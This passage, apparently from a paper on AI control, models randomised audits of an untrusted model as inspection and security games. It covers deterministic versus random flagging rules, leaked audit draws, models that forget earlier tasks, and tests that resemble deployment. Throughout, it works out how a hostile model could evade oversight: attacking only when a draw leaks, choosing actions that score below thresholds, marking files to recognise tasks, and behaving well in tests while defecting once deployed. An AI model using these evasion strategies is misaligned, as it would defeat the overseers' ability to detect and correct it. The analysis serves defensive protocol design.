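Suppose first that the score is either high or low, and that it is high for 25 per cent of honest actions and 75 per cent of hostile ones. A deterministic rule that flags all high scores flags 25 per cent of honest actions, which is well over the budget, and one that flags all low scores flags 75 per cent of them. So the only deterministic rule within the budget flags nothing.

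A randomised rule can do better. The likelihood ratio is 3 for a high score and 1/3 for a low one, so the blue team should use its whole budget on high scores. Flagging them 40 per cent of the time gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4 × 25 = 10 per cent and a detection rate of 0.4 × 75 = 30 per cent. Flagging a random tenth of all actions regardless of score would detect only 10 per cent.

The blue team could also use up its audit budget without randomizing by auditing, say, the first few high scores each day. The rule would then depend on the time of day as well as the score, and a model that knew the rule could wait until the day's audits had run out.

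Now suppose the score can be any number between 0 and 1. Honest actions are spread evenly over this range, while hostile ones have density 2*s* and so tend to score higher. The likelihood ratio is 2*s*, which rises with the score, so the best rule is a simple cut-off. Flagging every score above 0.9 uses the budget exactly and detects

$$\int_{0.9}^{1}2s\,ds=1-0.81=19\text{ per cent}$$

of hostile actions. By the lemma, no randomised rule does better. Flagging scores above 0.8 half the time, for example, gives the same false-alarm rate but a detection rate of 18 per cent.

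The two-valued score is cruder than the continuous score but detects more at this budget. A hostile action is three times as likely as an honest one to produce a high reading on the two-valued score, while the corresponding ratio for the continuous score never exceeds 2.

### When the other side chooses the evidence

An ordinary statistical test takes $f_1$ as given, but an inspector's opponent can choose among several violations, each with its own pattern of evidence. Avenhaus and colleagues therefore treat inspection as a game that extends hypothesis testing and has two parts. In the inner part, the false-alarm rate is fixed, the inspector picks a test, and the violator picks a form of violation. The inspector wants a high detection rate and the violator wants a low one, so this part is zero-sum, and the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the inspector's best test against any given violation. In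 the outer part, the inspector picks the false-alarm rate and the other side decides whether to violate at all. This part is general-sum because both sides may dislike false alarms.

A simplified case from nuclear safeguards shows how the inner part works. An inspector compares a plant's recorded stock with its measured stock at the end of each of four periods. Each comparison has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. The operator wants to divert a total of 4 kilograms and can split it among the periods in any way.

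If the inspector tests each period separately, with an overall false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, an operator who takes all 4 kilograms at once is caught 98 per cent of the time, but one who takes a kilogram in each period is caught only 53 per cent of the time. The lemma implies that the best test against an even split uses the total missing over all four periods. The error in that total has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, so the alarm level is about 2.56 kilograms, and the test detects a diversion of 4 kilograms 76 per cent of the time. This figure depends only on the total diverted, so the operator gains nothing by splitting it differently. The inspector can't do better than 76 per cent against an even split, so the two choices form a saddle point and neither side needs to randomise.

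Once the inner part is solved, the inspector may need only two numbers for the outer part, the overall probabilities of a false alarm and of non-detection. According to *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992), these are enough to determine the equilibrium test if neither side cares about time. In *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, Rothenstein and Zamir study an inspector who does care about time, with a loss that grows in proportion to the time between a violation and its detection. The inspection can produce either kind of error.

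For a blue team, the outer part can be the deterrence game, in which the model gains 1 from an unaudited violation and loses 9 from an audited one. Without a score, the team must audit just over 10 per cent of all tasks to deter violations. A score lets the team audit honest work less often, because only violations need an audit probability above 10 per cent.

| | Rule that just deters the model | Share of honest tasks audited |
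|---|---|---|
| **No score** | audit 10% of tasks | 10% |
| **Continuous score** | audit every score above 0.949 | 5.1% |
| **Two-valued score** | audit 13.3% of high scores | 3.3% |

An audit costs the blue team 1, so the two-valued score cuts its expected loss from 0.1 to 0.033 per task.

These figures assume that an audit clears an honest model. If the blue team penalised every flag without an audit, honest work would become less attractive too. With the two-valued score and a flagging probability of *q* for high scores, the model's expected payoff would be 1 − 7.5*q* from a violation and −2.25*q* from honest work. Deterrence would then require *q* above 19 per cent rather than 13.3 per cent.

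### When noise can replace the coin

With the continuous score, the lemma was enough to show that the blue team had an optimal rule that used no random draw. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) proved a much more general result in *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*. Suppose the evidence follows one of finitely many distributions, the decision-maker has finitely many options, and the distributions are atomless, which means that any set of outcomes with positive probability can be split into two sets that each have positive probability. Then every randomised rule, whether or not it is optimal, has a deterministic equivalent.

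The rule that flags scores above 0.8 half the time flags 10 per cent of honest actions and 18 per cent of hostile ones. A rule that always flags scores between 0.85 and 0.95, and no others, has the same two rates, since 0.95² − 0.85² = 0.18.

If there is a second kind of hostile action, with density 3*s*², the randomised rule detects 24.4 per cent of these actions, and the band from 0.85 to 0.95 detects slightly less, about 24.3 per cent. Two narrower bands, from 0.819 to 0.869 and from 0.931 to 0.981, together match all three of the randomised rule's rates, up to rounding. With more kinds of action, the blue team may need a more complicated set of scores to match the rates, but the theorem guarantees that such a set exists.

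The guarantee rests on an extension of Lyapunov's theorem. Each set of scores has a list of probabilities, one from each distribution. If there are finitely many distributions and all are atomless, Lyapunov's theorem implies that for any two sets, some third set has a list equal to the average of theirs. Tossing a coin to choose between two deterministic rules also averages two lists, so a single deterministic rule can produce the same probabilities. *Relations Among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures* (1951), a companion paper by the same three authors, develops the underlying mathematics.

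The two-valued score fails the condition because all the probability is on two outcomes, and the blue team can't split either of them. The blue team could instead attach an unrelated random number to each action and flag a high-scoring action when its number is below 0.4. That rule would be deterministic given the score and the number, but the number would itself be a secret draw.

The restriction to finitely many distributions also matters. A rule that flags every score half the time detects half of all hostile actions, whatever their distribution. No deterministic rule can match this against every possible distribution, because some hostile actions might score only inside the region it flags and others only outside it. Dvoretzky and colleagues give other counterexamples for the infinite case, along with conditions under which a deterministic rule can still come as close as desired to a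 randomized one. The number of options matters much less. *On Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2005) extended the result to practically any set of decisions and any loss function, so it also covers a blue team that can vary how thoroughly it audits.

### A score that the model can predict

In a control game, the theorem also requires that the model can't predict the score when it chooses its action. Even a model that is given the threshold, say 0.9, can't predict whether a hostile action will score 0.85 or 0.95, so the noise replaces the secret draw. The blue team can publish the threshold, but it must keep the score secret until the model has acted.

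The proviso fails if the model can work out the score in advance. Suppose it can find a hostile action with any score it likes. A threshold of 0.9 then catches nothing, because the model chooses an action that scores below it. Any other deterministic rule within the budget also leaves some scores unflagged, and the model chooses an action with one of those scores.

The blue team does best by ignoring the score and flagging every action with probability 10 per cent. The model picks a score where $\varphi(s)$, the probability of a flag, is smallest. That minimum can't be larger than the average of $\varphi$ over honest actions, which is the false-alarm rate. No rule can therefore guarantee a detection rate above 10 per cent, and flagging at random achieves that rate.

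The blue team may not know whether the model can predict the score. Take the two-valued score again, and let *r* be the probability that the model can give its hostile actions a low score whenever it wants. If the blue team flags low scores with probability *c*, the budget lets it flag high scores with probability 0.4 − 3*c*. It then detects a fraction *c* of the predicting model's hostile actions and 0.3 − 2*c* of the other model's. The expected detection rate is

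$$rc+(1-r)(0.3-2c),$$

which rises with *c* only if *r* is above 2/3. Below that level, the blue team should spend its whole budget on high scores.

Deterrence requires more caution, because a model that can avoid the audits may violate every time. With the two-valued score, the lowest expected loss for a deterrent rule was 0.033 per task. Under that rule, a model that could always score low would never be audited, and the blue team would lose 20 on each task. Auditing a random 10 per cent of tasks deters both kinds of model at an expected loss of 0.1 per task. Random auditing is better when *r* is above about 0.33 per cent.

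### A draw that leaks

Random audits have a similar weakness, since they depend on the draw staying hidden from the model until it acts. Here the model has the exact odds and sometimes the result of the draw as well, whereas the attacker in the air-marshal section might not know the odds.

In the deterrence game, let the blue team announce an audit rate of just over 10 per cent, and let the draw be revealed to the model on 5 per cent of tasks. On the other 95 per cent the model complies, because a violation isn't worth the risk. When it sees the draw, it complies if an audit is coming and violates if not. The blue team loses 1 for each audit and 20 for each unaudited violation, so its expected loss is

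$$0.1+0.05\times0.9\times20=1.0.$$

Without the leak, the announced audit rate would give a loss of 0.1. If the draw leaks on one task in twenty, the loss is 1, the same as from auditing every task.

With an audit rate *p* high enough to deter a model that hasn't seen the draw, and a probability $\lambda$ of a leak, the loss is

$$p+20\lambda(1-p).$$

The formula is the same as for a model that may have nothing to lose, with $\lambda$ in place of *r*, so the cut-off is again 5 per cent. At exactly that level, the audit rate makes no difference, because the loss from each extra audit equals the loss it prevents.

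A heavier penalty doesn't help much when the draw can leak. Raising the penalty from 9 to 99 lets the blue team cut its audit rate from 10 to 1 per cent, which without leaks would lower its loss from 0.1 to 0.01. With a leak on 1 per cent of tasks, the loss falls only from 0.28 to about 0.21. No penalty can bring it below 0.2, because a model that has seen the draw violates only when it won't be caught.

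The model may instead get an unreliable hint on every task. Suppose the hint says either "audit" or "no audit" and is correct with probability *a* in both cases. After a "no audit" hint, the model revises its estimate of the audit probability downwards, and it violates if the new estimate is below 10 per cent. To deter it, the blue team needs an audit rate of at least

$$p=\frac{a}{a+9(1-a)}.$$

| Reliability of the hint | Audit rate needed |
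|---|---|
| **50% (worthless)** | 10% |
| **60%** | 14% |
| **75%** | 25% |
| **90%** | 50% |
| **99%** | 92% |

A blue team that doesn't allow for the hint can lose heavily. If it audits just over 10 per cent of tasks and the hint is right 60 per cent of the time, the model violates after every "no audit" hint, so 54 per cent of tasks have an unaudited violation and the loss is about 10.9. Raising the audit rate to just over 14 per cent cuts the loss to 0.14. A modest margin above the deterrent rate protects well against frequent weak hints, but it does nothing against a rare but fully accurate leak.

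Learning the draw might also take effort or mean lost opportunities for the model. Suppose this reduces its payoff by 0.3. If it learns the draw, it violates only when no audit is coming, so its expected payoff is (1 − *p*) − 0.3. This is positive unless the blue team audits at least 70 per cent of tasks, however large the penalty is. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, prove in a more general model that if an agent can give up some payoff to learn the draw before acting, the audit rate has a floor that heavier penalties do not lower.

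The surest protection against a leak is to make the draw after the model has committed to an action, when a leak can no longer affect its choice. This works if the audit can still stop the harm at that point. If reviewers have to watch the work as it happens, the blue team must make the draw earlier and keep it hidden for longer.

Leaks also distort what the blue team learns from its audits. With 10,000 tasks, a 10 per cent audit rate and a 5 per cent chance of a leak on each task, the blue team audits about 1,000 tasks and finds no violations, while about 450 violations take place on the other tasks. The violation rate in a random sample is normally an unbiased estimate of the overall rate, but here the model violates only when it learns from a leak that a task will not be audited. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) proves that the worst possible bias of such an estimate is the unaudited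 share of cases multiplied by a measure, from 0 to 1, of how well the agent can tell audited cases from unaudited ones. In the example this is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 per cent, which equals the rate of violations that the audits missed.

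## A model that cannot remember earlier tasks

A model can know less than earlier sections assumed. If an organisation sends it each task in a separate call, and the calls share no memory, the model may not know what it did on earlier tasks, or whether there were any. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, meaning that a player lacks information it had earlier in the same game. Such a model can still know the protocol and plan for the fact that it will forget.

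### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver in a bar plans the way home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). Driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and the driver knows that they won't remember, on reaching an exit, whether they have already passed one.

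No fixed plan gets the driver home. Always exiting gives 0 and never exiting gives 1, so tossing a coin in the bar to choose between these plans can't give more than 1 on average. But the driver can also randomise afresh at each exit. Continuing with probability *p* each time gives an expected payoff of

$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2,$$

which is largest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

A mixed strategy makes one random draw over whole plans, while a behavioural strategy makes a fresh draw at each decision. Harold Kuhn published a theorem in 1953 showing that the two are equivalent for a player who remembers everything, but they aren't equivalent for a forgetful player. The driver needs fresh draws, while in other games a single draw is better because it coordinates the player's choices. Piccione and Rubinstein call the driver's condition "absentmindedness", which means that a player can't tell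 whether it has already faced the same decision. They also prove Isbell's 1957 result that a lone decision-maker can gain from randomising only if it is absentminded.

The example became famous for a puzzle about what the driver should do on reaching an exit. Under the best plan, three out of every five exits the driver reaches are first exits, so on reaching one, the driver should believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that, given this belief, the driver would prefer to exit with probability 2/3 instead of the planned 1/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. If the driver can change only the current choice and expects to follow the original plan at the other exit, leaving now has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing has the same expected payoff, 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6,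 so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. The model in the games below is likewise assumed to keep to whichever plan was best in advance.

### Two tasks and one audit

Suppose an untrusted model does two tasks and the blue team can audit one of them. The first unaudited attack does harm, and an audited attack ends the game before any harm is done. The blue team's loss is the probability of harm, which the model tries to maximise.

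If the model knows which task it is on, always auditing task 1 is certain to fail, because the model waits and attacks task 2. If a fair coin decides which task to audit, harm occurs with probability 1/2, whichever task the model attacks.

Now suppose the model can't tell the tasks apart, so it can only attack with some probability λ whenever it gets a task. If the blue team always audits task 1, the model does harm only if it holds back on task 1 and attacks on task 2. This has probability λ(1 − λ), which is at most 1/4. If the blue team uses the coin, the model can attack every time and do harm whenever the audit falls on task 2, so the probability of harm is still 1/2.

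| Probability of harm | Model knows which task it is on | Model can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Always audit task 1** | 1 | 1/4 |
| **Fair coin** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The deterministic protocol now beats the coin, and it also beats every other randomised protocol. If the blue team audits task 1 with probability *a*, the probability of harm is

$$a\lambda(1-\lambda)+(1-a)\lambda=\lambda(1-a\lambda).$$

For any λ, this never increases as *a* rises, so the blue team should set *a* to 1. A secret draw was useful against a model that could wait for the unaudited task, but a forgetful model can't wait on purpose, so the blue team loses nothing by being predictable.

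The model reaches 1/4 only because it randomises separately on each task. If the two calls always led to the same choice, auditing task 1 would prevent all harm. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) analyses a one-player game with the same payoff, *x*(1 − *x*), in which a player who uses no randomness gets nothing.

### A zero-sum game where the order of moves matters

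In the game just described, the blue team's loss is 1/4 whether it or the model commits first. In other games with imperfect recall, the loss can depend on who commits first, even if the game is zero-sum and both sides can randomise.

Suppose the model performs two tasks, each with one switch. On each task, it flips the switch with probability λ. Harm is possible only if it flips both switches or neither, and the blue team can guard against one of these two cases. If the team guards against the model flipping neither, harm occurs when it flips both, which has probability λ². If the team guards against the model flipping both, the probability of harm is (1 − λ)².

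Let the blue team commit first, choosing the first guard with probability *q*. The probability of harm is

$$q\lambda^2+(1-q)(1-\lambda)^2.$$

The model's payoff is convex in λ, so its maximum is at λ = 1 or λ = 0 and equals the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*. The blue team minimizes this by choosing *q* = 1/2, for a loss of 1/2.

If the model has to commit first, the blue team sees λ and chooses the guard that leaves the smaller of λ² and (1 − λ)². The model's best choice is λ = 1/2, and the probability of harm is only 1/4. So

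$$\min_q\max_\lambda=\tfrac12\qquad\text{but}\qquad\max_\lambda\min_q=\tfrac14.$$

Von Neumann's minimax theorem does not apply here because the model can't average its strategies. To be safe against both guards, it would have to flip both switches half the time and neither the other half. No value of λ produces that pattern, because independent draws will sometimes flip just one. In the terms of *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), the set of behavioural strategies need not be convex.

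A coin shared across the two tasks removes the problem. The model flips both switches on heads and neither on tails, so it does harm with probability 1/2 whichever guard the blue team chooses. The value is then 1/2 no matter which side commits first. The shared coin doesn't help the model if the blue team has already committed, because a lottery over plans can't be better than the best plan in it. It helps only if the model has to commit first, which could happen if the blue team measured how often the model flips switches and then chose the guard.

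*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has a similar example with a penalty kick. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice, and can score only if the two match. The shooter's guaranteed payoff is 0 if the shooter commits first and 1 if the goalkeeper does. The shooter knows which of the two choices they are making, so the gap doesn't depend on absentmindedness. The same is true of the switches, since a model that could tell the tasks apart but not coordinate its draws would still get only 1/4 if it committed first.

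Tewolde and colleagues prove that a two-player zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium exactly when this gap is zero. The game with the switches therefore has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. When *q* = 1/2, the model does better by moving to an extreme, and at either extreme the blue team does better by changing its guard. Tewolde and colleagues note that choosing whole plans at random would restore an equilibrium, but that this implies a form of memory.

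### Why forgetting makes games harder to solve

If both players have perfect recall, linear programming can solve a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of its game tree, because the expected payoff is linear in suitably chosen variables. Under imperfect recall, the payoff involves products of unknown probabilities and becomes a polynomial such as λ(1 − λ). Gimbert and colleagues show that every polynomial is also the payoff of some one-player game with imperfect recall, so finding the best plan can be as hard as maximising an arbitrary polynomial.

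For one player, it is NP-hard to decide whether any strategy reaches a target payoff. The problem stays NP-hard even when it is guaranteed that either some strategy reaches the target or every strategy misses it by at least a fixed amount, for some amount below an eighth of the payoff range. For two-player zero-sum games, Tewolde and colleagues show that distinguishing games that have an equilibrium from games that lack even an approximate one is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, so it is believed to be hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly. Milder forgetting helps only partly. In A-loss recall games, players lose information only by forgetting their own actions, but *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) proves that computing a maximin strategy is still NP-hard.

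When the blue team commits first and has perfect recall, the hard part is finding the model's best attack. The harm from any one attack is linear in the audit probabilities, so the worst-case harm is a convex function of them. A computer can minimise this function fairly easily if it can find the worst attack for any given probabilities. But finding that attack is a one-player problem with imperfect recall, and missing it makes the protocol look safer than it is, as in the double oracle method.

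Some methods do give reliable upper bounds on the harm. To prove that always auditing task 1 limits the harm to 1/4, one can write

$$\tfrac14-\lambda(1-\lambda)=\big(\lambda-\tfrac12\big)^2.$$

A square is never negative, so no λ can give more than 1/4. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) uses a computer to search for proofs of this kind. For each degree, the computer finds the lowest upper bound it can prove with squares of polynomials up to that degree, and the bounds approach the true maximum as the degree rises. In games with several players, a related procedure converges to an equilibrium if one exists and otherwise to a proof that none does.

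Such proofs take much longer as games grow. Zheng and colleagues generated random one-player games with three actions at each decision point and payoff polynomials of degree four. The average running time grew from 0.02 seconds with two decision points to 44 minutes with nine. Local search, which starts at a random point and repeatedly makes small improvements, was faster in all but the smallest games. It found the best strategy in 71 to 88 per cent of attempts on average, depending on the size of the game and the degree of the polynomial, but in some games the rate was about 1 per cent.

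*Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall*, by Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues (2016), gives another way to compute bounds when no player is absentminded. Their algorithm approximates each product of unknowns in a form a linear program can handle, then refines the approximation where it is too loose. It reaches any chosen precision, though possibly after exponentially many steps. It typically solved random games with up to 5,000 states in a few minutes. They also warn that counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard learning method for large games, can settle on a strategy arbitrarily worse than the best one. This method reduces regret separately at each decision point, and with imperfect recall, small regrets at every point no longer guarantee a small regret overall.

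Only methods without bounds are practical for larger games at present. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built 61 test problems, some of which describe a developer who tests an AI agent in several scenarios before deploying it. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer finished on 28 per cent of the problems, none of which had more than about 100,000 nodes. Fast local methods handled problems with millions of nodes, and they found the best answer in every tabulated case where the solver had established it. But the paper also constructs a problem where all the local methods tested stop at a strategy arbitrarily far below the best, so a blue team relying on them could badly underestimate an attack.

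### Tests that look like deployment

Forgetting can also make tests informative. A hostile model that recognises a test will behave well until it is over. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes an agent that looks after a user's money and can invest it, for a payoff of 1, or steal it, for a payoff of 3. The user first runs the agent once in simulation and doesn't deploy it if it steals there. An agent that can't tell simulation from reality, and steals with probability *p* each time, expects

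$$(1-p)^2+3p(1-p)=1+p-2p^2.$$

The model does best by stealing with probability 1/4, which gives it an expected payoff of 1.125. If it could distinguish the simulation from reality, it would invest in the simulation, steal in reality and get a payoff of 3.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) turns this idea into a general model of testing. A principal has an AI system that may be aligned or misaligned, and cannot punish it or restrict what it does once deployed. The principal can run *N* tests, each offering the same choice between a good and a bad action as the real task. The system knows the number of tests and the rule for deployment, but it forgets each episode and cannot tell a test from the real task.

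An aligned system prefers the good action. If a misaligned system is deployed, the good action gives the principal *G* and the system −1, while the bad action gives the principal −1 and the system *R*. If the system is not deployed, everyone gets 0. The misaligned system would therefore rather not be deployed than do good work.

Suppose the principal commits to deploying the system only if it chooses the good action in every test. A misaligned system that does so with probability γ each time expects

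$$\gamma^N\big[R(1-\gamma)-\gamma\big],\qquad\text{which is largest at}\qquad \gamma=\frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}.$$

With *R* = 4, the formula gives the following results.

| Number of tests | Good action in each episode | Misaligned system passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40% | 40% |
| **5** | 67% | 13% |
| **10** | 73% | 4% |
| **20** | 76% | 0.4% |

Chen and colleagues call the improvement in behaviour the disciplining effect and the detection of misaligned systems the screening effect. More tests make a misaligned system behave better on each one, but its chance of passing them all falls. It will never choose the good action more than 80 per cent of the time, because deployment would then have negative value for it. As the number of tests grows, the principal can therefore screen out misaligned systems almost perfectly.

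In some cases the principal would rather deploy a disciplined system than reject it. Let *G* be the value of a good action relative to the harm of a bad one, and *R* the system's ratio of good actions to bad. The system is worth deploying if *R* is above 1/*G*. For a system that does good work 80 per cent of the time, this means 0.8*G* must be more than 0.2. If it is, the principal can commit to deploying any system whose share of good actions in testing is above a threshold just under 80 per cent. With many tests, a misaligned system will behave just well enough to pass almost every time. If *G* = 1, the principal gets about 0.6 from deploying it. This arrangement is unlikely to suit a blue team that fears sabotage. If a bad action does a hundred times as much harm as a good one does good, *G* is 0.01, and the system is worth deploying only if *R* is above 100.

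### What survives without commitment

A principal that can change its mind after the tests can still screen systems, but in equilibrium it never gets more than it would by knowing which systems are aligned and deploying only those. If a misaligned system behaved well enough to be worth deploying, the principal would deploy every system regardless of its test results, and the misaligned system would have no reason to behave well. With *R* = 4 and *G* = 1, two tests are enough for the principal to reach this limit. The misaligned system then chooses the good action half the time, which makes the principal indifferent about deploying it.

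The principal could also leave the system's memory intact and keep the number of tests secret. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, and the principal deploys the system after that many good actions in a row. A misaligned system with *R* = 4 does best by choosing the bad action in the first episode, which has only a 1% chance of being real. Chen and colleagues show that if the principal can commit to the plan, random testing can do as well as forgetting when the number of possible tests is large. Without commitment, random testing doesn't help, because the plan sometimes requires the principal to deploy an untested system, and a principal who is free to change its mind won't do so unless it already trusted the system enough to skip the tests. Forgetting is therefore most valuable when the blue team can't commit to a plan.

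The model relies on realistic tests that the principal can grade without error. Chen and colleagues suspect that the most valuable tasks, such as long projects, may be the hardest to simulate and grade. They also note that a misaligned system may behave worse if it expects a similar system to get another chance after it fails.

### How far a blue team can rely on forgetting

A model without memory may still work out which task it is on. The files it works on can contain evidence of an earlier task, and it could leave a mark in them for a later call to find. In the game with two tasks and one audit, a model that marked task 1 and recognised the mark on task 2 would defeat the deterministic protocol, unless the reviewer of task 1 removed the mark. Even a task number or a date might be enough to tell the tasks apart. Supposedly isolated agents have also found ways to communicate, which the next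 section describes.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) addresses the objection that a capable agent could always expose a simulation by running a randomly chosen experiment. It argues that simulations can still be indistinguishable from reality in practice, at least under certain conditions.

Screening can work even when the system sees clues about whether an episode is real. Chen and colleagues prove that a principal who can commit still screens almost perfectly with enough tests, provided every clue appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. The system would gain nothing from deployment if it behaved well after every clue, so it must misbehave after some clue, and that clue will eventually appear in a test, though this may take many tests. If the system attacks only after a clue that appears in one test in a thousand, the chance of catching it is 63 per cent after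 1,000 tests and 95 per cent after 3,000. If a clue appears only in deployment, the system can attack after that clue and no test will reveal it.

A blue team with one audit for two tasks can also allow for its uncertainty directly. Let *s* be the probability that the model can tell which task it is on, and let the team audit task 1 with probability *a*, where *a* is at least one half. A model that can tell attacks task 2 and does harm with probability *a*. One that can't tell does best with λ = 1/(2*a*), which gives 1/(4*a*). The expected loss is

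$$sa+\frac{1-s}{4a}.$$

If *s* is below 20 per cent, the blue team should always audit task 1, and if *s* is above 50 per cent, it should toss a fair coin to decide whether to audit it. Between those values, the best probability of auditing task 1 is $a=\tfrac12\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$, or about 76 per cent when *s* is 30 per cent. A team without a good estimate of *s* can toss the coin, which limits the probability of harm to 1/2 however much the model remembers.

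## How people and AI systems respond to randomised oversight

The protocols in earlier sections assume that a model works out and plays its best response to the odds of an audit. People often fail to do this, and laboratory experiments have measured how far their choices are from the best response. Experiments on language models are newer, and few directly test how the models respond to the odds of an audit.

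### Quantal response

The usual alternative to best response is quantal response, in which better replies are more likely than worse ones but none is certain. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, assume that an attacker picks target *i* with probability

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}},$$

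where $U_i$ is the attacker's expected payoff from that target. If λ is zero the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs, so a value fitted to one game may not suit another.

In the airport police example, one patrol protects two targets, A and B. If the patrol covers A with probability *c*, the attacker's expected payoff is 4 − 5*c* from A and 3*c* − 1 from B. At *c* = 1/2 these are 1.5 and 0.5, so the attacker picks A 73 per cent of the time if λ is 1 and 95 per cent if λ is 3.

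The best commitment against an attacker who always best-responds was *c* = 5/8, where both targets are equally attractive. At this value, an attacker who follows the formula picks B half the time, however large λ is.

| Attacker | Police loss if A's coverage is 5/8 | Best coverage of A | Loss with the best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **λ = 1** | 3.5 | 0.32 | 1.51 |
| **λ = 3** | 3.5 | 0.46 | 1.15 |
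| **λ = 10** | 3.5 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| **Perfect best response** | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The maximin coverage of 1/6 gives a loss of 1.67 against all of them.

In the game where a violation gains the model 1 if unaudited and loses it 9 if audited, a best-responder stops violating as soon as the audit rate passes 10 per cent. With λ = 1, the model still violates half the time at that rate, 27 per cent of the time at an audit rate of 20 per cent, and 2 per cent of the time at 50 per cent. At an audit rate just over 10 per cent, the blue team would therefore lose about 9.1, compared with 0.1 against a best-responder. Its best rate would be about 57 per cent, for a loss of 0.65.

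### Eight gates and three guards

Yang and colleagues tested defender strategies with an online game modelled on the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport, in which three guards protect eight gates. Players see each gate's probability of being guarded, the reward for opening it unguarded and the penalty for getting caught, then choose one gate. The researchers recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid them a cent per point and gave no feedback until the end. Seven sets of payoffs and ten defender strategies made 70 games, each played by 80 to 91 people.

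The three strategies based on quantal response did best overall. Each beat maximin by a statistically significant margin in all seven payoff sets. Each also beat the strategy from DOBSS, the airport solver that assumes perfect rationality, in six. In five sets they beat COBRA, the leading method until then, which allows for attackers who choose any nearly optimal target and who misjudge the odds after seeing only a few draws. Korzhyk and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which players had only limited observations of the defender, and a strategy that allowed for this kind of misjudgement did best.

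The published payoffs for one of the 70 games help explain why DOBSS did badly. Its guard probabilities make every gate worth about 1 point to the attacker, and it assumes the attacker will break the tie by choosing gate 2, which gives the defender 5.8. But it leaves gate 6 unguarded, and the defender loses 6 points if that gate is attacked. If players find all the gates equally attractive, quantal response predicts that each gate gets an eighth of the attacks, and the defender's average payoff is about −0.3. A strategy built for λ = 0.76 gives the defender only 3.2 at gate 2 but makes the most harmful gates less attractive to the attacker. Against an attacker with that λ, the defender's predicted average is about 2.1.

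Some of DOBSS's losses therefore come from the strong Stackelberg convention, which assumes the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so even perfectly rational players could have caused them. But players also made many errors. Across all 70 games, about two-thirds did not choose the gate that the perfect-rationality model predicted.

Maximin had the lowest average payoff in some games, but it usually did best against the individual player who hurt the defender most. DOBSS was among the worst on that measure. A blue team that cares mainly about rare disasters might reasonably prefer maximin, even though quantal-response strategies did better on average.

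Quantal response also has weaknesses. In a further experiment with 80 people and four new payoff sets, Yang and colleagues tested a version that gives extra weight to the least guarded gate. It did significantly better than the standard version in the two sets where the defender lost heavily if that gate was attacked. More than 10 per cent of players had chosen the gate when the standard version left it poorly guarded.

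Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, argue for robustness instead of a fitted model of the attacker. Their method, MATCH, limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from the best reply. In the two-target game, suppose the police want any such departure to lower their payoff by no more than it lowers the attacker's. They should then cover A 35 per cent of the time, because at that level a switch from A to B lowers each side's payoff by 2.2. Against an attacker with λ = 1 they would lose 1.52, almost the minimum, without having estimated λ.

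The survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) calls MATCH the best algorithm up to 2013. It also describes a later version of quantal response that replaces the attacker's expected payoff with a weighted sum of a target's coverage, reward and penalty. People may look at these features separately instead of combining them into an expected value.

### Patrols against poachers

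Wildlife patrols are a good way to study these models in the field, because rangers change their routes repeatedly and poachers can adapt. In field tests in Uganda and Cambodia, rangers found more snares in areas that a statistical model had marked as high-risk than in areas marked as low-risk. This suggests that poachers' choices are partly predictable, but is weak evidence about deterrence. Rangers record only the snares they find, so a drop in recorded snares could mean that poachers gave up, moved elsewhere or hid their snares better. Poachers also have to guess the odds of meeting a patrol, whereas the players in the laboratory saw those odds on the screen.

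### Do language models respond to the odds?

A clean test would tell a model the exact probability of an audit, vary that probability while keeping the penalty fixed, and count violations. None of the experiments below does this, so there is little evidence on whether violations fall as audits become more likely.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, come closest to testing how AI systems respond to randomised oversight. They had twelve language models act as a purchasing chatbot told to keep costs down. An environmental regulation favoured certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Some prompts contained nothing about enforcement. Others described an audit as "unlikely" with a fine of $2,400, "possible" with a fine of $4,800, or "likely" with a fine of $7,200. Each model answered each version of the prompt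 25 times.

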